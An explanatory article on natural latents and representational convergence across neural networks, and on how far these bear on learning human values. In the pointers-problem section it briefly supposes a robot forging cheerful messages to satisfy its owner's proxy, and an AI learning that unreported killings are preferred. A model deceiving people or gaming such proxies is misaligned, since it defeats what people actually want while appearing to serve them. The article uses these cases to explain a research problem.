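Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. Wentworth and Lorell note that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew attention to this possibility, in which theories agree about every observation but differ completely in their internal structure. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. She assumes only that his variable, like hers, mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, meaning that it accounts for all the dependence between them.

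If Alice uses a natural latent, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent, because every mediator determines it. Only a natural latent gives this guarantee. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it mediates, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of $X_1$. He might also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of each piece alone, which is the redundancy condition.

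For example, suppose the two pieces are the patterns of raindrops on a house's front and back windows. The intensity of the rain is roughly a natural latent for them. If a robot predicts both patterns as well as its owner does, and its internal variables fully explain why the windows get wet together, then those variables determine the intensity of the rain, even if nothing in the robot looks like a concept of rain. The theorem could cover the owner's values only if those values also left traces in more than one part of the world.

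The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's variable may contain much that Alice's doesn't, so she can't necessarily reconstruct it. The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that they will. A system that must make predictions with limited bandwidth benefits from using the smallest mediator, and a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail benefits from tracking information that is redundant across them. Experiments on trained networks test more directly whether learners use natural latents.

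In practice all the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, using the entropy $H$, which is the average uncertainty about a variable. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the two pieces still share once $\Lambda$ is known, $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is an upper limit on the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing one piece, $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)$ or $H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$. With two pieces, the standard rules for entropy give

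$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1),$$

$$I(X_1;\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

Putting the second line into the first gives the approximate theorem:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

For Alice and Bob, the mediation error applies to Bob's variable and the redundancy error to Alice's. When both errors are small, knowing Bob's variable can leave only slight uncertainty about Alice's.

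### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and splits the results into two sets of 500. The flips are independent given $\theta$, so $\theta$ mediates exactly between the two sets.

Redundancy is harder to satisfy. The natural estimate of $\theta$ from one half is the fraction of heads, and its standard error is

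$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{500}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.022 \quad\text{at } \theta = 0.5.$$

If one half gives 250 heads, the bias $\theta$ could easily be 0.48 or 0.52. Either half gives little information about the later decimal places of $\theta$. Since there are infinitely many of them, the entropy of its exact value remains infinite.

Rounding the bias reduces the redundancy error, but the rounded value no longer explains everything the two halves have in common. When the bias is unknown, the halves share about 3.4 bits of information. Approximate calculations give the following errors.

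| Variable | Uncertainty left after seeing one half (bits) | Information the halves still share (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | Infinite | 0 |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Which fifth | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Above or below 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

Whether the coin favours heads is an excellent redundant variable but a poor mediator. Coins with biases of 0.55 and 0.95 both favour heads, so even for someone who knows that the coin favours heads, the first 500 flips still help a great deal in predicting the rest. Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias is a reasonable compromise. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, the theorem guarantees that knowing it leaves at most $2\times0.44 = 0.88$ bits of uncertainty about the tenth, out of the 3.3 bits needed to specify one.

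More flips improve the precision but don't eliminate these errors. With a million flips, the standard error would be about 32 times smaller, so rounding to intervals 32 times narrower would produce roughly the same errors as rounding to tenths does now. The halves would share about 8.4 bits instead of 3.4, so the errors would be a smaller fraction of the total.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a related case with two batches of 1,000 flips. The redundant variable is a batch's median, meaning whether most of its flips were heads. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, so by their theorem the bias determines a batch's median to within about 0.12 bits. Since a batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and keeping the errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

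The grouping of the flips matters as much as the rounding. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so no useful variable is redundant across single flips. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a die and recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes 1,000 rolls as fixing a die's bias only to reasonable precision.

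### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The exact bias seems like the kind of variable that should count as natural under the theory, so it is awkward that its uncertainty is infinite. It does better under an older definition, which keeps mediation but replaces redundancy with the requirement that, once one piece is known, the other adds almost no information about the latent, so $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$ and $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$ must both be small. A variable that meets this definition is called a stochastic natural latent, and one that each piece nearly determines is called a deterministic natural latent.

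For the coin, seeing the second half of the flips after the first shrinks the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The errors for the exact bias are therefore 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit.

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a more everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether the person in front of it has goose pimples. If both effects have about the same threshold temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature by checking for goose pimples, but they still don't know the exact temperature. The corresponding deterministic latent is which side of the threshold the temperature is on.

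According to the post announcing *Natural Latents*, an earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents, which gave a less satisfying guarantee and required an ugly caveat throughout. Wentworth and Lorell could switch to deterministic latents without losing generality only if every approximate stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. They announced a proof of this in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in it that nobody could repair. The translation theorem does not depend on that proof, but the error put in doubt how often the theorem would apply.

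A year later Lorell (2026), in *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent*, announced a new proof, which took about a month's work with language models. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It establishes that for some constant $C$, and for any two observables with finitely many values, every latent $V$ has a deterministic counterpart $\Gamma$ with

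$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma) + H(\Gamma\mid X_1) + H(\Gamma\mid X_2) \;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2\mid V) + I(V;X_1\mid X_2) + I(V;X_2\mid X_1)\,\big].$$

For the coin, the right-hand bracket is 1 bit and rounding to tenths makes the left-hand side about 1.5 bits, so switching to a deterministic latent increases the total error only modestly. For the general case, Lorell's proof gives $C = 1771$. If a stochastic latent's errors total 0.01 bits, this guarantees only that some deterministic latent has errors totaling at most 17.7 bits, a bound that would be useless for a small system. Commenters soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one reported a proof that it can't be below 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2.

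He says the proof is unfit for human readers, so for now people have to trust the checking. A commenter who had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement confirmed that the proof also settles that version, so the software is unlikely to have proved the wrong statement.

### When predictions almost agree

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, which two real learners never do. Wentworth's 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions need not give nearly identical natural latents.

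A cable takes in a million random bits, $X_1$, and puts out a million bits, $X_2$. If the cable works, the output equals the input, and the natural latent is the whole million-bit message. If the cable is broken, the output is unrelated noise, and the natural latent is empty because the two ends share nothing. Call these two distributions $P_0$ and $Q_0$. Alice is almost sure that the cable works and Bob is almost sure that it doesn't, but each allows a tiny chance that the other is right:

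$$P = (1-2^{-50})\,P_0 + 2^{-50}\,Q_0, \qquad Q = (1-2^{-50})\,Q_0 + 2^{-50}\,P_0.$$

The usual measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence favouring one over the other when the first is true. Here it is about 50 bits in both directions, which is tiny beside the two million bits being predicted. Alice can use the whole message as her latent and Bob can use an empty latent, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit, yet their latents differ by a million bits. Longer messages increase this difference, so no general bound on it can depend on the divergence alone.

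The counterexample disproves the theorem that Wentworth wanted, but it is less worrying for learners that share an environment. Fifty bits of evidence correspond to odds of about a thousand trillion to one, so Alice and Bob disagree very strongly about the cable. If they compared the first hundred bits at each end, they would agree. Commenters on the post doubted that two agents trained on similar data would differ in this way, and one compared the example to a single decisive experiment that changes how a field describes the brain. A sudden change of concepts is reasonable in that case, so a correct theory would have to allow it.

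The post also offers a partial fix. Alice and Bob can each build a latent by resampling, which means randomly redrawing each end of the cable from their beliefs about it given the other end. Their new latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the two agents agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value implies about the cable. A later addition to the post proves a bound of this kind for any pair of distributions. The error in this bound grows with the number of variables, so it works best for small groups.

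### Dividing up the world and reading the code

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Chan, Lang and Jenner had objected that every definition of a natural abstraction depends on such a choice. Suppose two mugs always travel on the same tray, so both are on the left side of the kitchen or both are on the right. The side is redundant because it can be inferred from the position of either mug. If the mugs are instead described by their midpoint and the distance between them, as physicists often do with particles, the side is no longer redundant, because the distance gives no information about it.

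Wentworth answered that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because influences travel locally. He argued that no sensible observer would use variables that mix together five distant patches of space. One critic remained tentatively sceptical, since describing many particles by their centre of mass also seems sensible. The 2025 theorem does not resolve this, because it assumes that the agents agree on a division.

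The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation is to carry out. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a function, like those used in cryptography, that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in the input. If a robot's variables encoded how hard it was raining only through such a function, the theorem would still hold, but a probe would find nothing. Wentworth agreed that his results left out how systems encode their abstractions. Locating a concept in a network requires a simple encoding, such as a single direction, which the existing theorems don't guarantee.

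Even a readable natural latent may combine several concepts. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, so the natural latent for the patches is the pair. Temperature and the product of temperature and speed together contain the same information as that pair. A robot that represented temperature and the product would therefore satisfy the theorem as well as one that represented temperature and speed, although its owner has a word for speed and none for the product. Wentworth's hypothesis also includes the idea that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so that speed counts as one but arbitrary mixtures don't. The theorems about natural latents don't establish this.

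### Many concepts at once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, partly separates the bundle. It deals with many latent variables instead of one, and labels each by the set of observations it helps to explain. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation sorts the information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

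*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how the theory scores a model. For any set $S$ of observations, take every latent variable that contributes to at least one of them, and add up their entropies, each conditional on the variables above it. The total can't be lower than the entropy of the observations themselves:

$$\sum_{Y \text{ contributes to } S} H(Y \mid \text{variables above } Y) \;\ge\; H(X_S).$$

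A model is a perfect condensation if the two sides are equal for every set $S$. A model that puts everything into one large latent variable does badly, because explaining a single observation then requires the information for all of them.

The summary illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters arranged in two groups. Predicting each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the full set of 36 and badly on most smaller sets. A model with separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share does much better on most sets. It still isn't perfect, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. In a perfect condensation, any single observation is enough to work out every latent variable above it, which is the redundancy condition again.

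Eisenstat proves that if two models are both perfect condensations of the same observations, their latent variables determine each other in groups. Each group consists of the variable that belongs to a given set of observations, together with all those above it, and in either model it determines its counterpart in the other. Natural latents are the special case in which one variable at the top explains everything that the observations share. When the scores are imperfect, information may end up in neighbouring variables. A more general theorem, which *Research Directions in Condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, then bounds how well one can recover a concept in one model from a slightly larger group of variables in the other.

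A metal bench beside the gear might have the same temperature but no rotation. If we observe the bench too, temperature belongs to the larger set of observations, which includes the bench, so two perfect condensations must agree on temperature separately. They must also agree on temperature and speed taken together. One could still store the speed while the other stores the product of speed and temperature, because anyone who knows the temperature can convert one into the other. The theory therefore identifies a concept on its own only where observations separate it from related concepts.

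## Whether different systems learn the same concepts

Only experiments can show whether trained networks meet the theorems' conditions, and experimenters first have to decide what would count as having the same concepts. For two household robots from different makers working in the same kitchen, the loosest standard is that both represent the same things as similar. For example, both might represent a mug as closer to a teacup than to a frying pan. A stricter standard is that someone can translate one robot's activations into the other's. The strictest is that both robots have the same features and use them in the same way. Each would have a direction for fragility, for instance, and would slow down when its activations extended far along that direction.

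Someone who found where one robot represents the owner's wishes could reuse that work on the other robot only if the two met one of the stricter standards. Most of the published evidence is about the loosest standard.

### Counting shared neighbours

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and images and text correspond to those shadows.

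Their main measure counts shared neighbours. Take 1,024 pictures with captions, one of them a picture of a mug. A vision model turns each picture into a vector, and the ten pictures with the vectors most similar to the mug's are its neighbours. A language model finds ten neighbours for the mug's caption in the same way. If three of the captions belong to pictures on the first list, the mug scores 3/10. Averaging over all $n$ items gives the mutual nearest-neighbour score,

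$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k},$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of $k$ neighbours of item $i$. Identical neighbours throughout give a score of 1. Two unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 here.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models by measuring how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The shared fraction reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but means that a picture and its caption typically shared fewer than two of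 their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks have a bias towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world made of discrete events. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Its best representation $f$ satisfies

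$$f(x_a)^\top f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of seeing the two observations together and $c$ is a constant. If a camera and a caption writer both record every event without losing anything, two photographs occur together exactly as often as the two matching captions do. The right-hand side is then the same for both apart from the constant, so a network that sees only photographs and one that sees only captions learn the same similarities.

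Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows. "A mug on a shelf" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can also express things no photograph conveys, such as a belief in freedom of speech. The scores rose when they used more detailed captions, as their argument would predict.

### Near and far, coarse and fine

Other measures of similarity had also seemed to show convergence. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once instead of only the nearest neighbours. If $\bar K_{ij}$ and $\bar L_{ij}$ are the similarities of items $i$ and $j$ in the two models, after centring,

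$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}},$$

which works much like a correlation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the size of the networks can inflate this score. Even unrelated representations score above zero, by an amount that grows with the number of activations per item divided by the number of items. Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 30 layers give 900 chances of a lucky one.

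To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that looks only at short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and they name this weaker claim after Aristotle. The remaining CKA correlation of 0.45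 is still weak evidence for wider convergence.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarser than it seems. When the mug has only 1,023 possible neighbours, its ten nearest may include a jug and a bowl because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. With more to choose from, a vision model might match a car to others photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to others that mention the same make.

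When Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same kind, such as two vision models, the scores held steady as the collection grew, even though a larger collection makes the test stricter. Agreement between images and text also held steady when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection. Vision and language models thus both seem to place mugs near other crockery, but seem to differ in which mugs they place closest together. Koepke and colleagues think the agreement that survived the shuffling test is this coarse agreement, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%. They also found that the improvement with better language models levels off for recent ones, and that richer captions don't produce agreement on fine detail.

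*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such conflicting results by arranging the criteria for agreement in a single lattice, ordered by which criteria imply which others. For example, two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but models can agree on every neighbour and still differ on distances. Whether networks converge therefore depends on the criterion, and coarse agreement can miss distinctions that matter for value learning. A robot could group its owner's teapot with all other teapots, as she does, but have nothing in its representation that marks hers as irreplaceable.

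### Translation without a dictionary

Text-embedding models turn a passage into a single vector, which search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. The vectors from two models usually have nothing obvious in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between them without seeing the same passage in both. This could work if the two sets of vectors had the same distinctive shape, much as someone could line up two street maps of a town with all the names removed.

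Vec2vec has an adapter for each model and a shared network between them. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Training also requires that a vector translated there and back returns close to where it started, and that passages which were similar before translation remain similar afterwards. For one pair of models, vec2vec picked out the right vector 91% of the time, and removing any one of these requirements reduced this to roughly zero.

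Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. They then translated new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Three of the five text models in the main test were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and for most pairs of these three, the vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other pairs, which are more informative, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec found the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time.

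Accuracy fell on unfamiliar material. For the same pairs of models, it ranged from 53% to 100% on tweets and from 1% to 60% on medical records. Translation into the text vectors of CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded at most 35% of the time. The method also needs a lot of text. When the number of passages from one of the models was cut from a million to 50,000, it was right 81% of the time, and with 10,000 it was right only 1% of the time.

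These results show much more than shared neighbours, because translation relies on the overall arrangement of the vectors. They are consistent with the results on images and text, since here both models read text and learned to place similar meanings close together. Both sets of training passages also came from one collection, Natural Questions, which pairs people's search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Two robots that had read much the same books might therefore allow this kind of translation, but vec2vec gives less reason to expect it if one of them had learned about kitchens mainly through its cameras.

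### Which features recur

A high similarity score doesn't identify the concepts that two networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tried to identify them in 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model they made a table $S$ of the similarities between all pairs of photographs, and looked for a table $W$ with no negative entries such that

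$$S \approx WW^\top.$$

Each of the 50 columns of $W$ is a dimension on which every photograph has a score, and two photographs are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. The researchers matched each model's dimensions one to one with every other model's and measured how well the matched dimensions agreed, correcting for chance.

Agreement ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Running the analysis twice on a single model typically gave 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached about 64% of the achievable agreement. People looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They could find no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% had a theme that involved meaning, such as animals, food or household objects. Models with more of the shared dimensions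 also predicted people's similarity judgements better.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find human concepts in a network, but the idiosyncratic dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones did. Mahner and colleagues also found that neither a model's size nor its performance explained how many shared dimensions it had, which fits poorly with the idea that models converge as they become more capable. Because they chose the number 50 themselves, the analysis can't show how many concepts a model has, though their main results hardly changed with other numbers.

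Language models may draw their categories differently from people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and Soffer (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on how people categorise things. For instance, people agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but think a robin is the better example. Grouping things into categories reduces the information needed to describe them, but loses detail about how members of a category differ. Shani and Soffer found that the models compress more aggressively than people and come closer to the theoretical optimum for this trade-off, while people keep distinctions that look inefficient by that standard. Models designed to encode text matched human categories better than much larger models designed to generate it.

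The result creates a tension between the first two premises of the argument for easy value learning. Premise 1 relies on pressure to describe the world in few variables, and premise 2 requires those variables to resemble the ones people use. If people's categories are less compressed than the optimum, more pressure to compress could move a system further from those categories and make it drop distinctions that people care about.

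None of these studies tests whether two networks use a feature in the same way, but model stitching comes closer. Researchers use a simple trained layer to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then test whether the combination works. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise scenes and found that the combination performed well. The early layers, which respond to things like edges, were more interchangeable than the later ones, where one would expect to find concepts such as ownership.

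Networks can also behave alike but have different internal representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits through different training histories. Pairs matched to within 0.2 percentage points in accuracy still had measurably different representations. The average difference was 0.153 across 20 pairs after 10,000 training updates and 0.190 across five pairs after 50,000, so further training did not appear to reduce it.

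### Natural to which observer

Some critics of Wentworth's hypothesis doubt that the world alone determines which concepts are natural. One of them, writing on LessWrong, imagines a game in which a player can turn each pixel on a six-by-six board black or white. Two systems see the board through the same sensors and differ only in their goals. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other earns points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If memory is too limited to store a separate rule for each pixel, the first system will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle".

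Sensors and memory also affect which concepts a system learns. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and one with unlimited memory could play either game with a list of 36 rules and no concepts. The critic concludes that systems share concepts when they have similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn the same concepts.

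Defenders reply that the hypothesis is about which concepts an environment makes easy to learn, in computation and data. A system with narrow goals will use only some of the natural concepts, but a general one, which has to predict and do many things, will need nearly all of them unless it uses enormous amounts of computation or data. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would learn it in their first snowy winter. Another commenter put both players on the same board, where each has to predict the other's moves and so has reason to learn all four concepts.

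A second objection, from an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on physics. The essay argues that even to summarise a jar of gas, Wentworth's favourite example, someone has to choose which microscopic states to treat as the same, a choice called a coarse-graining. Suppose a partition separates two isotopes of argon at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes it so that the gases mix. A chemist who can tell the isotopes apart would say that the entropy has risen, but one who can't would say that nothing has changed. The essay also argues that theories of different scales don't fit together smoothly enough to give one hierarchy of concepts, and points out that all data come from instruments that people designed to measure what interested them.

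The objection is right that physics doesn't determine which questions observers ask. But if two observers want to predict the same things with similar instruments, the behaviour of the gas largely determines which summaries will help them, whatever kind of mind they have. A robot and its owner share many questions about the kitchen, though they may share fewer about themselves. Yudkowsky has written that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but that it may have no notion of something being easy to understand, because easiness isn't in the environment. Much of what the owner wants depends on how tired, bored or embarrassed she is. Defenders could answer that she is part of the robot's environment, so a robot that has to predict her will need those concepts, as the two players needed each other's.

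A hypothesis that can explain away every counterexample in this way predicts very little, so its defenders need to say what would count against it. One defender points to the claim that natural abstractions are discrete, which implies that even limited agents should draw their concepts from a fixed set rather than a continuum. A fair test would give many systems the same surroundings and sensors, limited memory and a wide mix of tasks. The results would count against the hypothesis if systems that predicted equally well had concepts that nobody could translate, or concepts that varied continuously from one system to the next. The digit networks are only weak evidence of this kind, because recognising digits is a narrow task and concepts that are represented differently may still be translatable.

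### The same world or the same library

Different networks might learn the same concepts because those concepts reflect the world, or because most large networks learn from text and photographs that people produced. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which reports convergence, acknowledges that fully independent training data are unattainable at the scale of current models, and that separating the two causes is still an open question. Comparing images with text is of limited help, because people decided what to photograph and what to write about it.

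Architecture is another possible cause, and researchers can check for it by testing networks before training. In Mahner and colleagues' study, untrained vision networks had almost none of the shared dimensions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for language models, with a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Network size can inflate CKA, so the two results may not conflict. But a high CKA between trained language models is not enough to show that they have learned the same things.

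Experiments in artificial worlds can test for convergence without using human text. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes models that developed similar representations of a synthetic world after training on separate sets of tasks in it. A shared world can therefore be enough to produce convergence, at least when the world is simple and each model has several tasks. But the models didn't necessarily learn new facts in the same way. When researchers added new entities to the world and trained the models further, certain tasks caused a model to store the new entities apart from everything it already represented.

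Mahner and colleagues found that models with more shared dimensions also better predicted activity in the macaque monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps it recognise objects. Macaques don't use human language, so language can't fully explain this result. But they are primates with eyes and brains much like ours, so the result provides little evidence about minds that are built differently or sense different things.

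Agreement between networks also doesn't establish what their shared variable refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that networks represent reality, because the networks could all have learned the same spurious correlation. For example, if most of the fragile things in a set of training photographs are shiny, two robots trained on them might have a matching direction that responds to steel saucepans as well as glassware. Even a perfect translation between the robots' representations would preserve this mistake.

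Why different systems learn the same concepts may not matter much for a robot that learned mostly from human writing, since it would have been exposed to its owner's categories either way. The cause matters more for predicting later systems, such as a robot that learns mainly by trial and error in a kitchen. That robot should learn the shared concepts too if they come from the world, but if they come from human text, it could become very good at housework using concepts its owner wouldn't recognise.

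## Finding human values among a model's concepts

The owner of a household robot may want a friend in another city to be happy. She never observes the happiness directly, but infers it from a smile on a video call or a cheerful message. The friend's happiness is therefore a latent variable in her model of the world. So are the friend, the cat and the teapot, which she infers from the light and sound that reach her senses. Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that almost everything people value is a latent variable, which makes it hard even to say what a value learner is supposed to learn.

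### What a goal refers to

Wentworth's model of a person is idealised. She has a probabilistic model of the world with observations $O$ and latent variables $Z$, and she chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(Z) \mid O, a\,].$$

Her choices depend on her expectation of $u$, but she wants $u$ itself to be high. If the robot forged cheerful messages from the friend, her expectation would rise but the friend would be no happier. She can also value things she will never find out, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. The robot can't learn from her behaviour how much she values things that her choices don't affect. This difficulty arises even though she is perfectly rational, so it is separate from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found.

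Asking people directly what they value doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news but miss killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns that they prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. The AI could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences correctly, and they might lack the concepts to understand some actions, as someone from before modern science would with genetic engineering.

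An AI can interpret a person's values using either the person's model of the world or its own. If it uses the person's, it inherits her mistakes. If it uses its own, the variables she cares about may be missing. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, but nothing in an accurate model would correspond to it. Trees are easier to match between models, because examining one tree gives information about others, and even an alien could notice the pattern. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. The theorems on natural latents give conditions under which a counterpart must exist, but they don't identify it.

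### Alignment by default

Earlier the same year, Wentworth had described how the problem might be solved by default. *Alignment By Default* starts from the observation that networks trained only to predict often have a simple embedding of trees, across a range of architectures and data sets. He attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction.

Wentworth extends this to human values. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction like "tree", and human values to be part of the information it contains, as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. Human values could be a natural concept even though evolution assembled them from whatever happened to work, since it assembled trees the same way. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values. In a later comment, he said this figure was about the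 inputs to human values, the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that the values themselves are a natural abstraction. A robot could therefore have clear concepts of the teapot and of the owner's annoyance without having a concept that combines everything she wants.

The last stage is training on data about what people want. Such data are a proxy, because they record what someone said or clicked. Wentworth hopes the network will reuse the concept of human values it already has, because that is easy and fits the data well. For this to work, the data must be good enough to favour that concept over irrelevant ones, but too noisy for training to lead the network to model how people produced the data, which would fit even better. He warns that it may not be possible to meet both conditions, and gives this stage a 10 to 20% chance if the earlier one succeeds.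 Multiplying by the earlier stage's chance of success gives 7 to 14%, which he rounds to about 10%. He puts the long-run chance at perhaps half that, because people would have to rely on the first system to design its successors without a sure way to tell that it was aligned.

### Retargeting the search

If researchers could read a network's concepts well enough, they could choose which one it pursues instead of leaving that to training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes that they find the model's concept of whatever they want it to pursue, find its planning process, and rewire that process to aim at the concept. He calls this retargeting the search. The plan assumes that the model has a suitable concept and that its planning process can accept different goals.

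Commenters mostly doubted the second assumption. A chess program plays well partly because of shortcuts that are useful only for winning, such as tables of solved endgames, which would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce shortcuts for many goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which helps guide a search to any destination. He would change only the outermost goal and let the system set its own subgoals. One critic accepted that a trained system could work this way, but still expected search to play a minor part in real systems, alongside habits tuned to their training.

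The first assumption matters more for value learning. Wentworth himself expects that researchers would have to build the target from the model's concepts, not find it ready-made, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He wouldn't want to try the plan on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that even if a model has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts may be very fuzzy.

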